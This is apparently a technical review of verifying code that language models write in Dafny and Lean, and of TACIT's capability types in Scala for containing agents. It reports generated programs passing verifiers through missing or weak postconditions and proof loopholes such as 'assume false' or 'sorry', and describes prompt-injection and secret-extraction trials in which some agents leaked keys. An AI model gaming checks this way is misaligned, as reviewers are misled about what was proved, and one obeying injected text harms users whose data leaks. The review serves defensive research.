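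Tan used a language model to rate the specifications in a larger collection of tasks and kept 1,149 tasks whose contracts seemed faithful and hard to exploit. On these, the reward of a newly trained 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. A 30-billion-parameter model did better when it could read Dafny's error messages and make up to four attempts, and its share of verified tasks rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis gives the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, but this compares the final results of two models of different sizes with different numbers of attempts.

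### Accepted without a specification

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what Dafny had proved about the programs it accepted. They reproduced an earlier system that writes a Dafny program, verifies it and translates it into Python, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 attempts. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had one that did not mention any condition or function from the specification, and only 1.9% had one tied to a named specification. On two harder sets of problems, this last share was 2.7% and 2.3%.

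The likely cause is the prompt, which the researchers copied from the earlier system. Its example shows a method with no postcondition, followed by a few test cases. Dafny assumes during verification that these tests will pass and checks them only when the program runs. It still proves that the program terminates and that its operations are well defined, but nothing general about the output. Even so, 92.6% of all attempts passed the ordinary HumanEval tests. The evidence that most of the programs worked comes from those tests, since almost any terminating program would have satisfied the verifier.

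Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference does not prove that a postcondition is empty. A method that doubles its input can have the postcondition `r == 2 * x`, which is complete without naming anything. A postcondition can also name a condition and still be empty, if that condition is true of everything. Their check is a quick test of form, so the 1.9% does not estimate how many programs had a meaningful contract. The 94.7% is more informative, since a method without a postcondition specifies nothing about its result.

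### Specifications that miss the intention

A postcondition that uses a named specification can still be too weak, like the sorting condition that lets Synquid drop repeated elements. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a method that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition uses a specification called MaxCorrect, which only requires the result to be at least zero, so a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] satisfies it.

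To measure such failures, they used their own system, which rejects any part of a program whose postcondition is not tied to a named specification. They then ran the fully verified Rust programs on hidden tests.

| Benchmark | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

Weak specifications may have caused the failures, but so could the translation from Dafny to Rust, the test software, time limits or errors in the tests. The researchers did not sort the failures by cause.

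A further check tests the specification instead of the program. It turns the postcondition into a small program and tests whether that program accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. The full procedure also compares the preconditions with the benchmark's. Of 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed these checks. The other programs gave the right answers on the tests, but they had been proved correct against specifications that did not match the task.

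### Proved correct but too slow

Breen and colleagues translated AxDafny's verified programs into Python and ran them on the original competition tests.

| Difficulty | Verified, of 100 | Passed the tests | Too slow | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of the recorded failures was a wrong answer. The contracts describe the output but set no limit on time or memory, so a model can choose a slow program because it is easier to prove correct. The translation to Python also slows programs down, because Dafny's sets and maps run less efficiently there than Python's own. The experiment does not separate the two causes. *P³* reports the same problem in Lean, where agents sometimes met the specification with programs that take exponential time.

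One remedy is to include running time in the specification, as ReSyn's types do. Another is to start from a slow verified program and look for a faster one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents search for a faster program together with a proof that it always gives the same result as the old one. The agents found such improvements in both single Lean functions and larger applications.

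### What a reviewer has to check

A reviewer should start with the specification, because the checker cannot compare it with what the user wanted. The specification needs a postcondition that rejects wrong outputs and a precondition that real inputs can meet. If the precondition allows only empty lists, for example, a sorting method can satisfy the specification without sorting anything. The reviewer also has to confirm that the model left the specification unchanged. AxDafny checks this automatically by requiring every original clause to reappear in the finished file.

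Even published specifications contain errors. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. Refutations can expose a different kind of error. Ganguly and colleagues list an earlier system that resolved 183 of the 189 VERINA statements and proved 160, so it refuted the other 23. In each case, the program did not satisfy the statement about it, and someone had to work out which was wrong.

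Both languages let an author postpone or skip part of a proof by adding an assumption or axiom, or by leaving the proof unfinished. This is useful during development, but the finished result can't be trusted if any of these gaps remain in the file.

| Loophole | In Dafny | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a proof unfinished | `assume` | `sorry`, `admit` |
| Declare a statement true without proof | `{:axiom}` | `axiom` |
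| Switch off a check | `{:verify false}` | `unsafe` |
| Use outside code that the checker does not examine | `{:extern}` | `@[extern]` |

A single false assumption makes any claim provable. For example, if a Dafny method contains `assume false`, every postcondition follows, even total = 5 and total = 6 together. The systems of Breen, Bursuc and their colleagues therefore search each file for such commands. Lean can also list every axiom a finished proof depends on, including those inherited from other files.

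Some axioms are legitimate, including the three standard ones that ordinary Lean mathematics uses. The VeriContest proofs need no others. The reviewer has to decide which axioms to allow, and that decision can change a published score. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), two configurations each solved 100 tasks under the benchmark's rules. Excluding proofs that used disallowed axioms reduced the totals to 96 and 89.

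The last item is the trusted base, the software that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. A Lean proof depends on the kernel, a small program that rechecks every step, whatever tool or model proposed it. A Dafny proof depends on more software, including the part that turns a program into formulas and the SMT solver that proves them. In both languages, the compiler and runtime must also be correct for the guarantee to apply to the running program. Translating a program from another language adds the translation to the trusted base. Ganguly and colleagues prove statements about Lean versions of Rust programs, so they ran both versions on the same inputs and kept only the programs whose outputs matched. Of the 2,356 puzzles they attempted, 2,045 passed this and every other stage. The matching outputs are good evidence that the translation is faithful, but only particular inputs were tested,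 and the proof itself covers only the Lean version.

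## Limiting what generated code can do: capability types in Scala

The contracts and theorems that language models prove in Dafny and Lean mostly describe the value a program returns. When a language model works as an agent, its programs also read files, run commands and send messages, and a full specification of what they should do rarely exists. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims for the narrower guarantee that a program can perform only the effects it has permission for. In the paper's system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), the agent writes its actions as Scala programs, which run only if the compiler accepts them.

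### What an ordinary function type leaves out

In most languages, a function from text to text has the type `String → String` whether or not it also writes to a file. Such effects are harder to trace when functions are passed as values. Suppose a program defines a function that writes its input to an open file, `log`, and then returns the input unchanged. If the program passes this function to `map`, the file grows by one entry for every element. The code of `map` never mentions `log`, but the function it receives carries the permission to write there. Someone reading `map` sees only a call to an unknown function `f`, whose type doesn't show that it can write to a file.

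### Capture sets

A capability is a program value that code must hold in order to perform an effect. An open file is a capability for reading or writing that file. Older capability systems control which code holds such values while the program runs. Scala 3's experimental capture checking also records them in types. *Capturing Types* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Odersky and colleagues, 2023) describes the calculus behind it.

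Each type can have a capture set, which lists the capabilities that a value of the type may hold. Scala writes the set after the arrow of a function type. If `net` is a capability for using the network, the types of functions from text to text include:

| Type | Capabilities the function may hold |
|---|---|
| `String -> String` | None, so the function is pure |
| `String ->{log} String` | `log` |
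| `String ->{log, net} String` | `log` and `net` |
| `String => String` | Any |

A function with a smaller capture set can stand in for one with a larger set, but not the reverse, so a pure function fits all four types. The compiler works out the set from the function's body and includes capabilities that the function reaches indirectly. For example, a logger object built from `log` has `log` in its own capture set, so a function cannot hide its use of the file by going through the logger.

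The set is an upper limit on the capabilities a function may use, so a function that writes to `log` only in a branch that never runs still has `log` in its set. As with other sound type systems, the compiler therefore rejects some harmless programs.

Capture checking adds little to compilation time. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that when the developers compiled Scala's standard library with it, capture checking took about half as long as ordinary type checking and less than 15% of the total compilation time.

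### A wrapper for confidential data

TACIT places confidential data in a wrapper called `Classified`. Its main method is a version of map:

```
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The thin arrow in `T -> U` means that `map` accepts only pure functions. Suppose `key` has the type `Classified[String]`, and the agent's program also holds an output file called `out`. The compiler treats two uses of `map` differently:

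1. `key.map(s => s.length)` passes a function of type `String -> Int`. The function is pure, so the compiler accepts it. The result has the type `Classified[Int]`, so the length is confidential too.
2. `key.map(s => { out.write(s); s })` passes a function that writes the key to the file. Its type is `String ->{out} String`, but `map` requires `String -> String`. Because `out` is not in the empty set, the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs.

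The program cannot avoid the check by opening a file inside the function, because TACIT's method for requesting file access needs a capability for input and output, which a pure function cannot hold. Printing a classified value doesn't reveal it to the agent, which receives only the text `Classified(****)`. The user sees the real content through a separate channel.

Odersky and colleagues use the wrapper for a request to compare confidential contracts and summarise the changes. A cloud model writes the program but never reads the contracts, so instructions hidden in a contract cannot redirect it. The program sends the differences to a second, trusted model, which returns a classified summary. This model reads the contracts but has no tools and no access to earlier prompts. A hidden instruction might still make the summary misleading, but it could not make the model send the contract anywhere.

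A function passed to `map` normally has to be complete before the wrapper's content is known. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by letting the function call a trusted local model to write more code once the content is available. The compiler checks the new code in the same place, where it must also be pure.

### A file permission that ends with its block

An agent may need a permission for one step and have no reason to keep it afterwards. TACIT grants access to files for the duration of a block of code. In simplified form, the method is:

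```
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)
    (block: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

It creates a file capability, `fs`, passes it to the block and returns the block's result. The symbol `^` marks `fs` as a value to track. The permission ends when the block ends.

A block that reads a file and returns its text is acceptable, with T standing for String. Suppose instead that the block returns a function that will read the file later:

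`() => fs.access("notes.txt").read()`

This function has the type `() ->{fs} String`, since it holds `fs`. T would have to stand for that type, but T must also be valid outside the block, where `fs` does not exist. No suitable T exists, so the compiler rejects the program. A list of file handles fails too, because each handle holds `fs`. An agent made this mistake in the experiments.

The types control how long the permission lasts, while the library checks at run time that each path is inside the permitted directory. If the program has a network capability, it can still send unwrapped text elsewhere after returning it from the block. To protect the text, the library has to return it in the `Classified` wrapper.

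### Three requirements for the language

Odersky and colleagues identify three properties that the agent's language must have:

- **Capability safety:** a program cannot forge a capability or conceal that it needs one.
- **Capability completeness:** every effect that matters for safety requires a capability, unless the system can contain the effect at run time.
- **Local purity:** a type can require that a particular computation uses only certain capabilities, or none.

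The `map` method of `Classified` relies on local purity. Older capability languages such as E and Joe-E cannot express local purity because they control capabilities only at run time. Local purity doesn't require the whole program to be pure, so an agent can still write files outside `map`.

Full Scala lacks capability safety because programmers can override the type system. TACIT therefore compiles agents' programs in safe mode, a restricted form of the language. Mazur, in *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!*, announced it as an experimental feature. Scala's *Safe Mode* lists six restrictions:

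| Restriction | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| No unchecked type casts or pattern matches | Relabelling a function that holds a file as a pure function |
| No features from the `caps.unsafe` module | Exempting a variable from tracking |
| No `@unchecked` annotations | Switching off the compiler's checks on a piece of code |
| No run-time reflection | Finding and calling a method by name, where the checker cannot see the call |
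| Capture checking always on, including for changes to data | Copying a secret into a shared variable from a supposedly pure function |
| Global objects only if they are safe themselves | Causing an effect through a library call that needs no capability |

Safe mode leaves exceptions outside the type system, because common operations such as division can raise them and declaring every possible case would be impractical. But an exception can carry information out of a pure function, so TACIT catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which it can also classify.

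A program with no effects would be of little use to an agent, so safe code may call library modules marked `@assumeSafe`. These modules can use the full language, so one could, for example, send an email after asking the user to confirm it. The compiler does not verify that such a module is safe, so the programmer who adds the mark has to, much as a reviewer of a Lean proof has to decide which axioms to accept. Code in safe mode cannot use the mark, because an agent could otherwise approve its own program.

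### The trusted base

TACIT's guarantee holds even if the model cooperates fully with an attacker. It depends on the Scala compiler (including the capture checker and safe mode), TACIT's library, the software that runs the program, and any local model that reads classified data. The local model's service also must not keep any record of its inputs that later queries could reach, and the type system cannot check this.

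The type system underlying capture checking has machine-checked soundness proofs. *System Capybara* (Xu, 2026) proves an extension of it sound in Lean. These proofs cover mathematical models of the language, so they do not rule out mistakes in the compiler. Odersky and colleagues add that safe mode needs a further proof that it delivers capability safety and local purity.

### Secrets in 131 trials

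To test the guarantee, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample software project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They ran 120 trials, pairing each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, which are texts placed in the material an agent reads to try to redirect it. In 11 more trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have authority to see them.

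Each model attempted all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the `Classified` wrapper and once with them as plain text. The table shows how often no secret appeared in the agent's output and how often the agent completed the legitimate task correctly.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified | Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | MiniMax M2.5, classified | MiniMax M2.5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No secret, 120 injection trials | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
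| No secret, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 27.3% |
| No secret, all 131 trials | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Legitimate task completed | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, protection depended on whether each model refused to reveal the secrets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed them in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven.

With the wrapper in place, agents still summarised a confidential incident report and anonymised employee reviews by sending the text to the trusted model. But the results do not show that types made Claude better at its tasks. Odersky and colleagues suggest that its lower score on plain text may be an artefact, since Claude often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

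The trials alone are modest evidence of safety. Even if they were independent, 131 trials without a leak would be consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence. The typing rule is the stronger reason to expect no leaks, and the trials mainly test whether the implementation follows it. The trials also do not isolate the effect of checking types before a program runs. In classified mode, the library also hides secrets when a program prints them, which a system without static types could do. A control with this redaction but no purity check would show how many leaks the types prevented by themselves.

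### The ported AgentDojo tests

AgentDojo is a public benchmark that plants prompt injections in the data an agent receives from its tools. Odersky and colleagues adapted its four domains to TACIT without changing the tasks or attacks. They compared the results with published figures for CaMeL, a defence that tracks at run time where each piece of data came from.

TACIT blocked all but one of 1,926 attacks across two models. In the attack it missed, the user asked the agent to book a hotel, and text planted in the reviews recommended a different one. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the answer contained the other hotel's name. The types had not let the agent violate the policy, which permits showing public reviews to the user. CaMeL also failed to block one attack.

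The two systems differed more in how many tasks they completed:

| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's scores comparable to CaMeL's. This is fair for banking, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed far fewer workspace and Slack tasks. CaMeL's 1.4% on travel is weak evidence that TACIT has an advantage, because it is so far below CaMeL's other scores.

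### The cost on ordinary tasks

Most agents call tools one at a time by sending each tool's name and inputs in a fixed data format. Odersky and colleagues compared this method with TACIT's typed programs on two benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates customer service conversations, and SWE-bench Lite contains 300 real software problems from GitHub.

| Benchmark | Model | Tool calls | Typed Scala programs |
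|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| τ²-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The typed programs did slightly better on every τ²-bench comparison but solved about five fewer problems on SWE-bench Lite. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the τ²-bench programs needed retries, usually one or two, and the compiler took less than a second per program. Capture checking is rare in training data, so these results are good evidence that models can learn to use such an interface from a prompt.

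These results don't show that types improve performance. A program can combine several tool calls with loops and conditions, which may help whether or not the language has types. Comparing typed Scala with an untyped language that offers the same operations would separate the two effects.

LACUNA, from the same research group, reduced task performance more. Its programs can call the model again and control the whole conversation, while the compiler checks each new piece of code against the variables and types around it. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. For retail tasks alone, the scores were 58.8% and 80.9%. The overall gap of 14 percentage points does not support Zhao and colleagues' description of LACUNA as on par with tool calls.

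The compiler rejected 22.4% of the retail programs that DeepSeek wrote for LACUNA. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, rejections reached 89% in the telecom domain. The rejection rate therefore depends on how much the model has to write and how well it writes Scala.

### Harm within the permissions

Capability types limit which actions a program can take, but they do not check whether a permitted action is right. An agent with permission to edit a directory can delete the wrong file in it. A prompt injection can still influence an agent if the resulting program uses only capabilities the agent already has. The user can grant fewer permissions, but an agent with too few cannot do its job. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala an introduction* raises the same problem for data, since an agent becomes less useful as more of the data it needs is classified.

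Information can also leak through timing if a pure function takes longer on some secrets than on others. TACIT does not address this, although types such as ReSyn's can prevent one form of this leak.

External commands are a larger gap because Scala's compiler cannot check what another program does when an agent runs it. TACIT restricts agents to a list of permitted commands, so the guarantee depends on which commands are on that list.

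### Faults in the checker

A bug in the capture checker can remove the guarantee without any sign in the agent's code. GitHub user Linyxus reported that the compiler had accepted a printing function as pure when a helper function did the printing and the print capability was defined in another file. With everything in one file, the compiler correctly rejected the program. The example shows that the compiler can fail to enforce the purity rule on which `Classified` depends, but it did not use safe mode, so it does not show that an agent could have exploited the bug in TACIT.

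Developers have continued to fix safe mode since its release. The release notes *scala/scala3 3.8.4-RC1* include corrections to its checks, and *scala/scala3 3.8.4-RC2* adds a rule against certain mutable references. In a later version, *scala/scala3 3.9.0-RC1*, the compiler no longer treats one kind of class as pure by default. Scala's documentation describes capture checking as "highly experimental and unstable".

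A forum post, *Capture checking and lateral escape of Labels*, describes a different weakness. In Scala, `break` normally leaves a block early, but if it occurs inside the standard `Try` construct, `Try` catches it and the program continues without leaving the block. Capture checking accepts this code. The post suggests a version of `Try` that accepts only pure code, which would prevent the mistake but also forbid ordinary effects inside `Try`.

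The group that developed TACIT and LACUNA also ran the experiments on them. VirtusLab's account isn't fully independent either, since the company's engineers work on Scala releases. The injections in the published trials mostly target the model, so an independent test would need to give an attacker time to look for faults in the compiler and library.

### Safe Haskell

Haskell separates pure functions from those with effects without using capabilities. A pure function from text to text has the type String → String, while a function that may also write a file has the type String → IO String. IO marks any computation that may have effects. Ordinary Haskell also has functions that hide these effects, so the types alone cannot protect against hostile code.

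Safe Haskell, a mode of the main Haskell compiler, closes these gaps much as Scala's safe mode does. A module marked Safe cannot import the functions that conceal effects, and it can import only modules that are safe or that their authors have marked Trustworthy. Like `@assumeSafe`, the Trustworthy mark makes a person, rather than the compiler, responsible for the code's safety.

Haskell's IO type shows that a function may have effects but not which ones, so a function that reads one file can have the same type as one that sends messages over the network. Library authors can define a restricted version of IO that offers only selected operations, and Safe Haskell prevents untrusted code from bypassing it. Scala's capture sets can name the particular file or connection that a function can use. Odersky and colleagues say that Haskell would need more elaborate types to represent individual capabilities.

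Haskell can use a polymorphic type to keep a value from leaving its block. The function runST, of type (∀s. ST s a) → a, runs a computation that creates and changes memory cells. The type of each cell mentions s, but the result type a cannot, so a cell cannot leave the computation. Scala's rule for file permissions works similarly, except that in Scala the type names the capability itself.

### Run-time sandboxes

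A sandbox limits what a program can reach while it runs, for example by allowing only certain directories and network addresses. VirtusLab describes several kinds, from containers to WebAssembly. A WebAssembly program has no input or output unless the host provides it. A sandbox can run code in any language and does not depend on a type checker. It can also limit memory and running time, which capability types do not.

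However, a sandbox usually controls access to resources but does not track how data moves between them. If an agent may both read a confidential contract and contact its cloud model, an ordinary sandbox would not stop it from sending the contract to the model. The sandbox could deny network access to the process that reads the contract, but then someone would have to split the task between processes. TACIT can enforce the separation inside one program, because the function that handles the contract has to be pure.

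Checking types before a program runs can also prevent half-finished actions. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a program that subtracts 50 from an account balance of 100 and then returns text where the caller needs a number. Python would change the balance before the error appeared, but Scala's compiler rejects the whole program, so the balance stays at 100. Checks that TACIT leaves until run time, such as testing a file path, lack this advantage.

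CaMeL can follow data as it moves through a program, but its interpreter supports only a subset of Python without user-defined functions. Odersky and colleagues argue that following data precisely through functions passed as values would require a computationally intensive analysis of the whole program. Capture checking avoids that analysis because each function's type lists the capabilities the function may hold, so the compiler can check one function at a time.

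Sandboxes are most useful for what TACIT's types don't cover. Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that the sandbox for shell commands in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also restricts any processes those commands start. A similar sandbox around TACIT would limit external commands and reduce the damage from a compiler fault. Odersky and colleagues recommend combining TACIT with a sandbox when security is critical.
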